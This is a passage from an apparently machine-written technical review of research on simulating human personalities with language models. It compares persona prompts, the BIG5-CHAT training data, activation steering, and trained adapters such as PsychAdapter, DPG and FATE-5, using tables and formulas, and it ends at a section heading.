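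In a smaller experiment that varied only the amount of detail, Bai and colleagues cut five of their standard profiles to a line or so each, such as "You are a 23-year-old woman." DeepSeek then took the inventory 300 times with each version. Its scores varied less from one attempt to the next with the full profiles. A clustering program also sorted the full-profile results by persona more accurately, scoring 0.98, compared with 0.73 for the short versions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

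Most of this gain came from the two most similar personas, women aged 21 and 23. The program could hardly tell them apart with the short prompts (0.08) but usually could with the full profiles (0.92). Detail therefore helped most when a short prompt gave the model almost nothing to distinguish two people. The fuller profiles made the personas more distinct, but not necessarily more accurate, because DeepSeek had invented the details and there were no real women to compare them with.

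### When added facts make personas more alike

Bhattacharyya and Singla tested whether adding detail to personas changed how much models' internal states differed between them. They began with personas that had only an age and a gender, and then added education, decision style (such as "analytical") and background. The model answered 72 questions about advertisements, websites and everyday life as each persona. The researchers averaged its internal states over the answers to get one list of numbers per persona, and then measured the average distance between these lists.

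| Model | Age and gender | With education | With decision style | With background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B, tuned | 14.38 | 7.55 | 6.33 | 5.90 |
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 7.13 | 6.89 | 5.97 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, tuned | 14.19 | 7.89 | 7.17 | 6.43 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 7.11 | 6.78 | 5.82 |
| Qwen3 8B, tuned | 7.81 | 4.40 | 3.51 | 3.60 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 4.10 | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.17 |

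The distance in the tuned version of Qwen 72B fell by 59% as facts were added, and most of the fall came with the first fact. Longer prompts were not the cause, since the distance stayed between 13 and 15.4 when the researchers described the same attributes in anything from 15 to 2,050 tokens (words or parts of words).

Bhattacharyya and Singla conclude that instruction tuning makes the collapse worse, since the distances in tuned models fell by a larger percentage. But with all the facts included, personas in the tuned models were about as far apart as those in the base models. The tuned models differed mainly when given only age and gender, which produced very large distances. A model told only that someone is a young woman may rely heavily on stereotypes of young women, and further facts may weaken them. The distances could therefore have shrunk partly because the personas became less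 stereotyped. No human benchmark exists for the distance between internal states, so the figures don't establish whether 14 or 6 is more realistic.

The result is also compatible with the clustering experiment on DeepSeek. For the two young women, the distance between their averages rose only from 2.00 to 2.57, and most of the improvement came from less scattered answers. Richer profiles could therefore bring personas closer together on average and still make them easier to distinguish.

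The study's more practical test asked models to predict whether a company's tweet would get high or low engagement. A panel of personas judged each tweet, and the researchers averaged the panel's predictions. These are the accuracies over three industries:

| Panel | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No persona | 49.88% |
| Personas with only age and gender | 61.80% |
| Automatically generated customer profiles | 52.66% |
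| Expert-defined customer profiles | 50.74% |

One of the customer profiles describes a 24-year-old semi-professional esports player in Helsinki who cares how well a computer stays cool. A similar test on marketing emails gave 70.00% for age and gender, and 58.57% for automatically generated profiles.

The comparison changes more than the amount of detail. The customer profiles describe the people a brand wants to sell to, but anyone may react to its tweets, so a panel of varied ages and both genders may be a better sample of the audience. Accuracy also depended on format, ranging from 53.8% to 63.7% when the researchers wrote the same attributes in six ways. That spread is slightly wider than the gap between simple personas and automatically generated profiles. There is good evidence that a detailed customer profile can fail, but weaker evidence that the detail causes the failure.

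### Real details and invented ones

Some of the disagreement may come from whether the details describe a real person or were invented by a model. When a prompt leaves something out, a model falls back on its default character. Without a profile, the three models that Wigler and colleagues tested rated themselves at about 5.0 out of 5 for honesty and between 1.0 and 1.3 for emotionality, while people averaged 3.43 and 3.29. A fact about a real person can replace part of that default, but an invented fact may strengthen the bias, because it comes from a model with the same default. Bai and colleagues call this a "double bias", since the model's preferences affect both the profile it writes and the answers it gives as the persona.

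Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, sampled age, sex, race and state from census data and had six open models add increasing amounts of detail, producing about a million personas in all. They then used the personas to simulate US presidential elections. Personas with only the census facts came closest to the real results. As the models added income and occupation, then political views and leisure interests, and finally free descriptions, the simulated vote moved to the left. With the fullest descriptions, every state voted Democratic in the Llama 3.1 70B simulation of the 2024 election. The simulated votes for 2016 and 2020 shifted similarly, although the models' training data probably included the real results. The descriptions also became more positive in tone as the models added detail.

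Bai and colleagues' narratives were also invented, yet they improved the match with people. The researchers asked the model for fears and a complicated inner life, which probably counteracted its tendency to write cheerful, capable characters. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) cites Kang and colleagues (2025), who found that longer backstories made answers on a test of social attitudes more accurate. The 2026 paper's own backstories came from interviews with a base model instead of a chatbot. Invented detail may therefore do the most harm when a chatbot supplies it without guidance, though no study here has compared the methods directly.

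Another advantage of real profiles is that their facts are all true of one person. *The Personality Trap* cites evidence that personas can become more biased when they combine traits that rarely occur together in surveys. Bhattacharyya and Singla created personas by combining the possible values of each attribute, so some of their richer personas may have had unusual combinations that were hard for the models to portray.

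### Whether the details bear on the outcome

Even a detailed record of a real person may not help much with a particular question. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed simulations of real survey participants, including 1,728 people who had answered 133 questions in 18 studies. The researchers wanted to know whether a model predicts how a person differs from everybody else, so they first subtracted the average human answer to each question:

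$$R^2=\operatorname{corr}\bigl(z_{pi}-\bar z_i,\;\hat z_{pi}-\bar z_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $z_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to question $i$, $\hat z_{pi}$ is the model's prediction, and $\bar z_i$ is the average answer of all participants. Suppose the average is 60 out of 100, and two people answer 50 and 70. A model that predicts 60 for both is off by only 10 points each time, but its predictions don't capture any difference between them.

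With GPT-4.1, $R^2$ was 0.10% for an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record, which included personality measures, cognitive tests and economic preferences. Real detail helped, but even the full record left over 95% of the differences between people unexplained. A rule that ignored the person and always predicted the average answer scored slightly higher on ordinary accuracy than the model (76.91 against 75.80 out of 100).

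Human inconsistency can't account for most of the variation that the language models failed to explain. In a second dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation around the average answer was stable. GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.28%. The records also contained information that the language models did not use. A conventional statistical model trained on the same records explained 9.00% in the first dataset and 15.35% in the second, although, unlike the language models, it learned from other participants' answers to each question.

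This helps explain why detailed personas can score very well in one evaluation and poorly in another. Ahn and colleagues describe agents that Park and colleagues (2024) built from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people. The agents reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves two weeks later. But as with Zhang and Ma's digital twins, giving the usual answer is enough for a high score. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed a similar evaluation of another set of simulated people, the model reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, while simply giving the average answer reached 92.6%.

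The full records were much more useful for some questions than for others. In the dataset with repeated answers, the model's predictions captured 13.4 percentage points of the variation in people's responses to particular policy proposals, but only 0.4 points on questions outside that task. People's reactions were about equally stable in both cases. Earlier survey answers may reveal something about a person's politics but little about how they will respond to an unrelated scenario. Ahn and colleagues note that the model might also have failed to use information in the records.

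Personal details may also fail to help when they have little bearing on the behavior being simulated. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that removing demographic and personality information had no consistent effect on how well models simulated people changing their minds. For Qwen3 32B, removing only the demographic facts made the simulation less accurate, but removing the personality traits as well made it more accurate. Neither kind of information had much effect on the people's own belief changes, so including it could do little to improve the simulation.

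Wigler and colleagues chose a very favourable outcome, because they put six traits into the prompt and then tried to recover the same six. Bhattacharyya and Singla chose a much less favourable one, because a customer's job and shopping priorities may have little to do with whether thousands of strangers will like a tweet. The attributes they added were also not Big Five traits, so their study doesn't show that describing an introvert more fully would make her more like other introverts. For a simulated pupil who is anxious about mathematics, a few true details about how such pupils react to mistakes would probably help more than pages about the pupil's hobbies.

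### Structuring the model's reasoning

Another remedy leaves the profile short and changes how the model uses it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, based their method, SPIN, on a theory by the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda. In the theory, personality consists of stable if–then patterns. Someone may be open with friends but guarded with strangers, and both reactions are typical of that person. SPIN divides the simulation into three separate requests to the same model:

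1. **Personality.** The model reads the profile, without seeing the task, and writes five trait scores and some rules, such as becoming defensive when there is a risk of betrayal.
2. **State.** The model receives these scores and rules and the situation, but not the original profile. It rates six temporary reactions, including trust, inner conflict and fear of exploitation.
3. **Decision.** The model sees only the state and the task, and chooses what to do.

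In one published example, a simulated student plays a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing but both do better if both cooperate. Her trust in the other player is 0.3 when she doesn't know his choice, 0.1 when she learns that he competed and 0.9 when she learns that he cooperated. She cooperates unless she learns that he competed.

Deng and colleagues tested SPIN on two sets of classic experiments: a 1992 set on decisions under uncertainty, which includes this game, and a 1993 set on students' comfort with drinking on campus and their beliefs about other students' comfort. They divided the distance between each simulated statistic and the human one by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If 40% of people cooperated and 60% of simulated people did, the score would be 0.80. The table gives the average scores. "Step-by-step" refers to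 the better of two prompts that added free-form reasoning to a profile.

| Model | No profile | Demographic facts | Life narrative | Step-by-step | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.805 | 0.811 | 0.846 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.714 | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.770 | 0.869 |
| Qwen 3.5 Max | 0.694 | 0.740 | 0.750 | 0.723 | 0.821 |

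The table is also a small test of richer descriptions. A life narrative did better than demographic facts with two models and worse with the other two, and with DeepSeek it did worse than no profile. SPIN had the best average with every model. Removing its state step lowered the average by 0.036 to 0.055, and removing its personality step lowered it by 0.021 to 0.033. Replacing the fixed traits and states with free-form notes also lowered the average for all four models, so the gain did not come only from extra reasoning.

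However, the traits and states may suit these experiments unusually well. Deng and colleagues chose them to cover the main sources of variation in the tasks, and fear of exploitation, for example, is obviously relevant to a prisoner's dilemma. Two sets of experiments are too few to show that the same list would work in other experiments.

The personality step may also add little individuality. Three of the published examples describe different participants, but all have scores of 0.7 for sensitivity to fairness, 0.8 for sensitivity to norms and 0.6 for reciprocity. The evaluation compared group statistics, so a set of near-identical students would score well if they reacted to each situation as the average student does. Only one group of measures concerned the spread of people's answers, and SPIN was the best method on it only with Qwen. With each of the other three models, at least one simpler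 prompt came closer to the human spread.

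## BIG5-CHAT and training on text by real people

Longer profiles and structured requests change the prompt but not the model itself, so the model still fills the gaps with whatever it already associates with extraverts. Li and colleagues tried to change those associations by training Llama 3 models on BIG5-CHAT, a set of 100,000 dialogues they derived from real people's writing.

Their objection to "the life of the party" implies that a model needs to know how extraverts write rather than what they do. Li and colleagues cite a 2010 study of bloggers that linked extraversion to words such as "friends" and "drinking", and openness to words such as "poet" and to frequent articles and prepositions. Few people would think to mention frequent prepositions in a personality prompt, but a model could learn this pattern from examples. Li and colleagues also argue that a prompt naming a few traits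 can distort a model's reasoning on unrelated tasks.

### From Facebook posts to dialogues

The method has four steps:

1. **Label the posts.** The researchers started with 846,304 Facebook posts that had Big Five scores. For each trait, they labelled the top third of the posts "high" and the bottom third "low".
2. **Train the experts.** They fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one per trait, to finish posts. Given "Openness - high" and the words "who's got time to eat?", for example, an expert had to produce the rest of the post: "I'll just have a can of frosting."
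3. **Write the dialogues.** They took 10,000 scenes from SODA, a collection of conversations written by GPT-3.5. One speaker's line stayed as it was, and Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote the other's reply under the influence of an expert. Each scene produced ten replies, one for each end of each trait.
4. **Train the final models.** They fine-tuned the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 on the replies.

The experts could not write the dialogues alone because their output was often incoherent in conversation ("rusted root at the lilac festival"). The larger model supplied the fluency. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Li and colleagues added the two models' scores:

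$$z_t^{\text{combined}}=z_t^{\text{base}}+\gamma\, z_t^{\text{expert}}$$

Here $z_t^{\text{base}}$ is the large model's score for a word at step $t$, $z_t^{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score, and γ sets the strength of the expert's influence, which was 0.5. Suppose a reply begins "Tonight I'd like to" and only two words could come next. With invented scores, the sum looks like this:

| Next word | Large model | Extraversion expert | Combined |
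|---|---|---|---|
| rest | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| party | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The large model alone gives "rest" a probability of 73%. Adding half the expert's score makes "party" the most likely word, at 62%. The researchers always took the highest-scoring word, so this reply would continue with "party".

Li and colleagues describe their method as adding the *difference* between the two models' scores, but their formula does not do this. When the highest-scoring word is always chosen, the formula is equivalent to a weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on the large model and one-third on the expert. The method they describe would weight the two equally. Either way, much of every "human-grounded" reply comes from the large model, which is an ordinary chatbot.

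The final training took two forms. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate replies at the requested trait level. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses pairs of replies to the same line. If the prompt asks for high openness, the open reply $y^+$ is the preferred one and the reply written for low openness, $y^-$, is the rejected one. Training then reduces

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

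where $x$ is the prompt, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, σ is the logistic function, and β (here 0.1) controls how closely the model stays to the original. The loss falls when the open reply gains probability relative to the other one. DPO therefore rewards a contrast between high and low, while supervised fine-tuning only rewards imitation.

The trained models still received a prompt that named the trait and its level, so the experiments compare prompting alone with prompting plus training.

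### Where the trait scores came from

Li and colleagues state that each post came with its author's trait scores, and they cite *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) as the source of the data. But the texts described in *PsychAdapter* are blog posts and tweets, and a program estimated the scores from the topics each text mentions, without using the writers' inventory scores. The program followed an approach from earlier research, such as *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015), which related the writing of 66,732 Facebook users to their self-reported traits.

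Li and colleagues may have used a different version of the data. But if a program scored the Facebook posts too, the labels measure how extraverted a post sounds rather than how extraverted its author is. An extravert with a broken computer probably writes about it much as anyone else would. That post would count as an extravert's writing if the labels came from an inventory, but not if they were based on wording. The top third would then contain the posts closest to the stereotype, which would make the training data something of a caricature.

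PsychAdapter's output fits this concern. The method feeds trait scores directly into a model's layers, and Vu and colleagues usually set a trait three standard deviations above or below average. Only about one person in 740 scores that high, and equally few score that low. With Llama 3 8B, very extraverted completions of "my hobbies are" included "shopping and partying", and very introverted ones included "reading and watching movies". Two personality psychologists sorted sets of texts from a Gemma 2B version into low, neutral and high levels with 87.3% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

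The accuracy of Li and colleagues' classifier also suggests that the labels were computed. They trained RoBERTa-Large, a small language model from 2019, to predict trait scores from the Facebook posts, and it was correct on 93.8% of unseen posts. Personality is normally much harder to predict from text. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits towards detecting psychological microtargeting* describes a model that predicted the inventory scores of 1,105 Reddit users from their writing, with an average correlation of 0.33. If scores are normally distributed, a model with that correlation would place about 61% of people on the correct side of the average, or 65% if the middle third were left out.

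When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on essays by students who had taken a personality inventory, its accuracy was only 50% to 60%. They attribute this to the essays being longer and more introspective than posts. Another possible explanation is that the first classifier's task was easier, since it only had to reproduce another program's ratings of the same text.

### Tests of the experts and the dialogues

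Li and colleagues used the Facebook classifier to compare the experts with prompted models. Each model received the first five words of 1,000 posts and a trait level to express. The classifier's label matched the intended level in 80.4% of the experts' posts and 59.2% of GPT-4o mini's.

The comparison favours the experts because they were trained on this exact task, with posts from the same collection used to train the classifier. When prompted models instead wrote a new post on the same topic, GPT-4o mini reached 78.5% and Llama 3 8B reached 78.2%. Both did better than the experts on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their biggest weakness was openness, where they reached about 65%, compared with 82.5% for the experts. So most of the original gap came from requiring the prompted models to continue someone else's sentence.

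In the human evaluations, two graduate students familiar with the Big Five judged 200 pairs of texts for each of three comparisons, without knowing which method had produced which text.

| Comparison | Quality judged | Li and colleagues' text better | Equal | Prompted text better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and prompted model finish the same post | Trait expression | 79% | 2% | 19% |
| Expert's post and a prompted model's new post | Trait expression | 67% | 19% | 14% |
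| BIG5-CHAT reply and prompted Llama 3 70B's reply | Trait expression | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| The same replies | Realism | 48% | 42% | 10% |

The last row is the best evidence that the method makes text more realistic. The students judged how human-like and convincing each reply was, and their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a reply can be convincing without resembling what people with that trait usually say. Also, the students rated the training data, not the output of the models trained on it.

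Some of the published replies read like stereotypes. After a friend named Sharif helps with a difficulty, the open character brings up an art project and calls him a "muse". The conscientious character wants to review what happened, and the introverted one goes back to a room to rest. Li and colleagues also found that some of the neurotic replies invented disasters with no basis in the scene, such as being trapped forever.

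They also compared the replies with earlier research on people's word use. Of the 37 differences they list between high and low levels of a trait, 27 match the direction found in people. For example, neurotic replies express more negative emotion, and extraverted ones mention friends more. There are also some striking mismatches, such as agreeable characters using "we" and similar words almost six times as often as disagreeable ones, when the cited research links agreeableness to using them less. Here the model seems to follow a stereotype of kind people more than the way they actually use language.

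### Inventory scores and trait correlations

The trained models answered the BFI and the 120-item IPIP-NEO. Each pair of figures in the table gives the average score under prompts for a high level of a trait, then under prompts for a low level.

| Model and inventory | Prompt alone | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, BFI | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, IPIP-NEO | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 |
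| Llama 3 70B, BFI | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, IPIP-NEO | 4.9 / 1.4 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training induces more pronounced traits than prompting does. For the 70B model, the plain prompt "You are a person with high extraversion" and its equivalents for other traits had already reached the top of the BFI, so training could only lower the scores at the low end, which it did by 0.3 at most. On the 8B model, neither training method beat the prompt consistently.

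More extreme scores are also not more realistic. The "high" posts came from the top third of the collection, and people in the top third on a trait don't, on average, give the strongest possible answer to every question. The 70B model's most extreme BFI scores, 5.0 (high) and 1.0 (low), came from a prompt made of trait adjectives. Li and colleagues reject that prompt as a fair comparison because many of its words also appear in the inventories. With ten BIG5-CHAT replies in its prompt, the 70B model had much milder IPIP-NEO scores of 3.7 and 2.3. They count this as a weaker result, but it may be closer to how people with moderately high and low scores answer.

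The correlations between traits bear more directly on realism. In people, a high score on one trait goes with slightly higher or lower scores on others, and a realistic method should reproduce those links. Li and colleagues calculated the correlations among the five traits in about 619,000 people's answers to the IPIP-NEO and in the answers each method produced. They then measured the distance between the two sets:

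$$d=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(r_{ij}^{\text{model}}-r_{ij}^{\text{human}}\right)^2}$$

A perfect match has a distance of 0. The distance was 2.10 for prompting, 1.55 for supervised fine-tuning and 2.06 for DPO. It covers 20 correlations between different traits (each pair appears twice), so dividing it by √20 gives the typical error in one correlation. That error is 0.47 for prompting, 0.35 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.46 for DPO. Supervised fine-tuning did best, but an error of 0.35 is still large when the human correlations are mostly weak. For example, two traits that correlate at 0.20 in people might correlate at 0.55 in the model.

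These correlations also come from the single-trait tests, in which every profile set one trait to an extreme. They mainly reflect how much a request for one trait changes the others, not how traits vary together in a realistic population. Li and colleagues give no margin of error for the distances.

No single training method did best on every test. In new SODA scenes, the classifier recognised the intended trait significantly more often in DPO replies than in prompted ones, but DPO barely improved the correlations. Supervised fine-tuning did improve them, but its replies in the SODA scenes were only about as recognisable as prompted ones. One might expect this pattern if DPO teaches a model to exaggerate contrasts, though Li and colleagues interpret the DPO result as greater psychological richness.

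### Effects on reasoning

To check whether giving the models a personality made them less capable, Li and colleagues gave them standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, social reasoning and truthfulness. The table gives percentages for the 70B model. The first two rows are averages over high and low levels of all five traits. The arithmetic problems come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

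| Test | No personality | Prompt alone | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine scores | 53.0 | 48.9 | 58.4 | 49.6 |
| The same without CommonsenseQA | 56.2 | 50.2 | 56.2 | 50.9 |
| Arithmetic, high neuroticism | 80.6 | 26.0 | 76.0 | 15.2 |
| Arithmetic, low neuroticism | 80.6 | 89.4 | 87.3 | 91.0 |

Li and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning improves several kinds of reasoning, but most of the average gain comes from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options. The original 70B model scored 27.0% on it, not far above guessing, while the smaller 8B model scored 51.8%. The format of the test probably lowered the 70B model's score, and the training happened to fix this problem. Without that test, supervised fine-tuning neither helped nor hurt on average.

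That result is still useful, because prompting lowered the same model's score by about six points. The difference was greatest for neurotic characters, whose arithmetic collapsed with a prompt alone but fell only slightly after supervised fine-tuning. A likely reason is that the training gave the model examples of how anxious people talk, making it less likely to portray anxiety by getting sums wrong. However, supervised fine-tuning cut the smaller 8B model's arithmetic score from 64.7% to an average of about 13%.

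Li and colleagues also compare the effects of individual traits with findings from psychological research. The 70B model generally did better with high conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low extraversion and low neuroticism, which they consider broadly similar to the pattern in people. After supervised fine-tuning, the average differences between high and low levels of these traits were only 1 to 3 points. The 8B model did better with high neuroticism than with low under all three methods, by as much as 19 points with DPO. This reversal between model sizes makes the results weak evidence that training has reproduced anything about human thinking. The 70B results could equally come from role-play, as with the careless characters that Fitz and colleagues prompted.

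### Who and what the dataset leaves out

Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their data. The median age of the Facebook users was 22, so the models may have learned how anxious young people write, rather than anxious people in general. GPT-3.5 wrote the scenes and the first speaker's lines, so the characters react to a chatbot's version of typical situations. Using people's own accounts might help. In *Beyond Discrete Personas*, Pal, Das and Srihari (2025) had Llama 3 70B generate dialogues from journal entries. They report that training on these dialogues improved the capture of personality traits by 11% on average.

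BIG5-CHAT is also limited by its labels, which mark each reply as high or low on one trait, so it cannot teach a model to be slightly introverted, or introverted and kind at once. *FATE-5* (2026), a method trained partly on these dialogues, describes their targets as "coarse and categorical". Combinations matter because prompts control traits much less well when they set all five at once, as Serapio-García and colleagues found. Li and colleagues suggest combining several experts but did not test this.

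### Essays and complete profiles

*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* tests all five traits at once and uses human text more directly. The researchers trained models on the student essays on which Li and colleagues' classifier had done so badly. The collection contains 2,467 essays averaging about 770 words. Each training prompt listed the writer as positive or negative on each of the five traits, and the model learned to produce that writer's essay. OpenAI's moderation system rejected about 300 essays, so the researchers left them out for every model.

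The researchers tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all released between 2023 and 2024. They also trained some versions on about half of the questionnaire items, with answers to match each writer's profile. For the open models, they tried DPO and a similar preference method called ORPO as well as supervised fine-tuning.

Training reduced the variability of the questionnaire answers by about 15% to 33% across three answer formats (a number, a phrase or a letter). The researchers conclude that fine-tuning makes the models more reliable to test. However, they calculated the variability over 32 personality profiles, half extraverted and half introverted, so a model that plays them well *should* give varied answers. If the figures pool answers across profiles, training may have reduced variability partly by making the characters more alike.

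The main test covered all 32 combinations of high and low traits. For each one, a model wrote an essay in character and then answered questionnaire items with the essay as context. An average above 3 counted as high, and a profile matched only if all five traits came out as intended. No model matched more than 3 of the 32 profiles. In the main comparison, only Gemma 7B before training matched three, and no trained model matched more than two. A version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety restrictions matched three after training, but safety training made little difference overall. Random guessing would match one profile on average, and three or more about 8% of the time, so these results are hard to distinguish from luck.

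Accuracy on single traits can hide this failure because the errors accumulate. If a model gets each trait right with probability $p$, and errors on different traits are independent, it gets the whole profile right with probability $p^5$:

| Accuracy on each trait | Expected complete matches out of 32 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.0 |
| 60% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 5.4 |
| 80% | 10.5 |
| 90% | 18.9 |

An accuracy of 60% per trait matches only one or two more complete profiles than guessing would. The errors may also not be independent. A model that got exactly four traits right every time would have 80% accuracy on single traits and never match a complete profile. The researchers give two examples in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 judged four of an essay writer's five traits correctly. In one, a student described a night out and "had a blast", and the model judged the student to be extraverted. The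 student's inventory indicated an introvert, and the rest of the essay is largely about being stuck at home.

Requiring a complete match is a strict standard. A score of 2.9 where the target was high counts as a failure on that trait, and a person near the middle of the scale could easily score on the other side when retaking the test. The questionnaire format may also have caused errors in some models' answers, because the main results used a scale on which 1 meant "Very much like me" and 5 meant the opposite, the reverse of the usual order. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that this training didn't help than that these models can't play a complete profile.

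The researchers conclude that free-form essays contain too few signs of personality to learn from. The poor accuracy of Li and colleagues' classifier on the same essays supports this. A model that imitated real introverts perfectly would fail most of the tests that researchers use, because ordinary text shows its writer's traits only faintly. Training on the most revealing text makes a trait easier to recognise but also brings back the caricature.

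*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* suggests collecting people's responses to specific situations that bring out a trait. For example, an anxious pupil's reaction to a wrong answer in front of the class should reveal more about anxiety than 770 words on whatever comes to mind, and nobody would have to pick out the pupils who sound most anxious.

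## FATE-5 and the comparison of prompts, steering and trained adapters

The BIG5-CHAT models still needed a prompt that named the trait. Other methods change the numbers inside the model and don't need trait words in the prompt. *FATE-5*, from October 2026, introduces one such method and compares it with a personality prompt and three rival methods, using both human and model judges. For the personality prompt, it uses the "80 out of 100" prompts devised by Cho and Cheong, who are two of its three authors.

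### How activation steering works

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and updates that list in a series of layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each state contains 4,096 numbers. Activation steering adds a fixed list to the state while the model generates text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the state at some layer, $v$ is the direction associated with a trait and $\alpha$ is the strength. If the first two numbers in $h$ are 2.0 and 1.0, and the first two in $v$ are 0.5 and −0.3, a strength of 2 changes those in $h$ to 3.0 and 0.4. A negative strength suppresses the trait.

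The best-known recipe for finding a direction comes from Anthropic's work on persona vectors (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which *PERSONA* applied to the Big Five:

1. A language model reads a description of the trait and writes five pairs of prompts, one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. It also writes questions that give the trait a chance to show.
2. The model to be steered answers 20 of the questions under every prompt, which produces 200 answers.
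3. The researchers average the internal states for each group of answers and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the trait direction.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that developers can use the same directions to monitor a model's character. But each direction comes from the model's own response to a personality prompt, so steering lets developers adjust the trait without making it more like the human one. If "You are an outgoing person" produces a stereotype, the direction will probably contain that stereotype too.

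It can also produce characters that are hard to get from a prompt. These are some of *PERSONA*'s results for Qwen2.5 7B, with a judge model scoring the trait from 0 to 100:

| Direction | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

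Steering made the model very nervous, whereas users found even "extremely" neurotic GPT-4o chatbots fairly calm. Steering hardly made Qwen self-interested, which the researchers attribute to safety training. This may be specific to that model or test, because the same method produced an antagonism score of 4.75 out of 5 on Llama 3 8B.

### PsychAdapter and DPG

A trained adapter is a small addition to a model, trained on examples to express a given profile. In PsychAdapter, training determines how much each trait score changes the state at every layer. The adapter adds 0.004% to the parameters of Llama 3 8B. Vu and colleagues offer it as an alternative to prompts, which they criticise for over-stereotyping. Vanderbilt University's *Today's AI talks like nobody. New research gives it real personality* (2026) suggests using it to simulate patients for trainee therapists. When the Llama 3 version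 wrote at five levels of a trait, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched sets of ten texts to the right level 67.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

DPG, introduced in *Dynamic Generation of Personalities with Large Language Models* (2024), changes the model's weights instead of its states. A second network, called a hypernetwork, takes the requested profile as input and produces a small set of matching weight changes, so nobody has to train a separate model for each character. The developers trained it on about 56,500 rounds of dialogue, some from novels and films and the rest written by language models in the voices of the same characters. GPT-4 scored each character's traits. The scores for a character varied about half as much in the model-written dialogue as in the original scripts, which is another sign of flattened personality.

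On 64 new profiles, DPG with Llama 2 7B had an average error of 3.83, compared with 6.21 for a prompted GPT-4 and about 7.07 for guessing. However, GPT-4 supplied the trait scores for both training and testing, so DPG may partly have learned how GPT-4 scores each trait.

### FATE-5's two stages

FATE-5 begins with a soft prompt. A language model normally converts each token of a prompt into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. In a soft prompt, training sets the embeddings directly, so they need not correspond to any words. A small network called the encoder takes five trait scores, each from 0 to 100, and produces 64 such embeddings, which go in front of the conversation. The language model's own weights don't change at this stage.

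The encoder learns partly from dialogue: about 30,000 examples from BIG5-CHAT and 16,000 Reddit comments by people with known Big Five scores. It also learns to fill in the BFI and the 120-item IPIP-NEO. No human answers exist for every possible profile, so the researchers calculated them from the target score $b$:

$$a=\begin{cases}\text{round}\left(1+4b/100\right) & \text{for an ordinary item}\\ \text{round}\left(5-4b/100\right) & \text{for a reverse-keyed item}\end{cases}$$

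For an extraversion score of 75, the right answer is 4 for "is talkative" and 2 for "tends to be quiet". Every other extraversion item follows the same rule, so the encoder learns to answer more consistently than people do.

The soft prompt made the model's text less fluent, and the second stage tries to repair this. For each of 200 random profiles, the model wrote five candidate replies. Llama 3.1 70B rated each reply's naturalness, $\nu$, and estimated the speaker's profile, $\hat b$. The reply's overall score was

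$$r=\nu-\lambda\,\text{RMSE}(\hat b,b),$$

where RMSE is the typical error across the five traits and λ was 1. A reply with a naturalness of 75 and an error of 30 scores 45, so it beats a stiffer reply with a naturalness of 50 and an error of 10, which scores 40. The researchers then used DPO to train a small set of extra weights to prefer the highest-scoring reply for each profile to the lowest.

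### Ratings by people and by judge models

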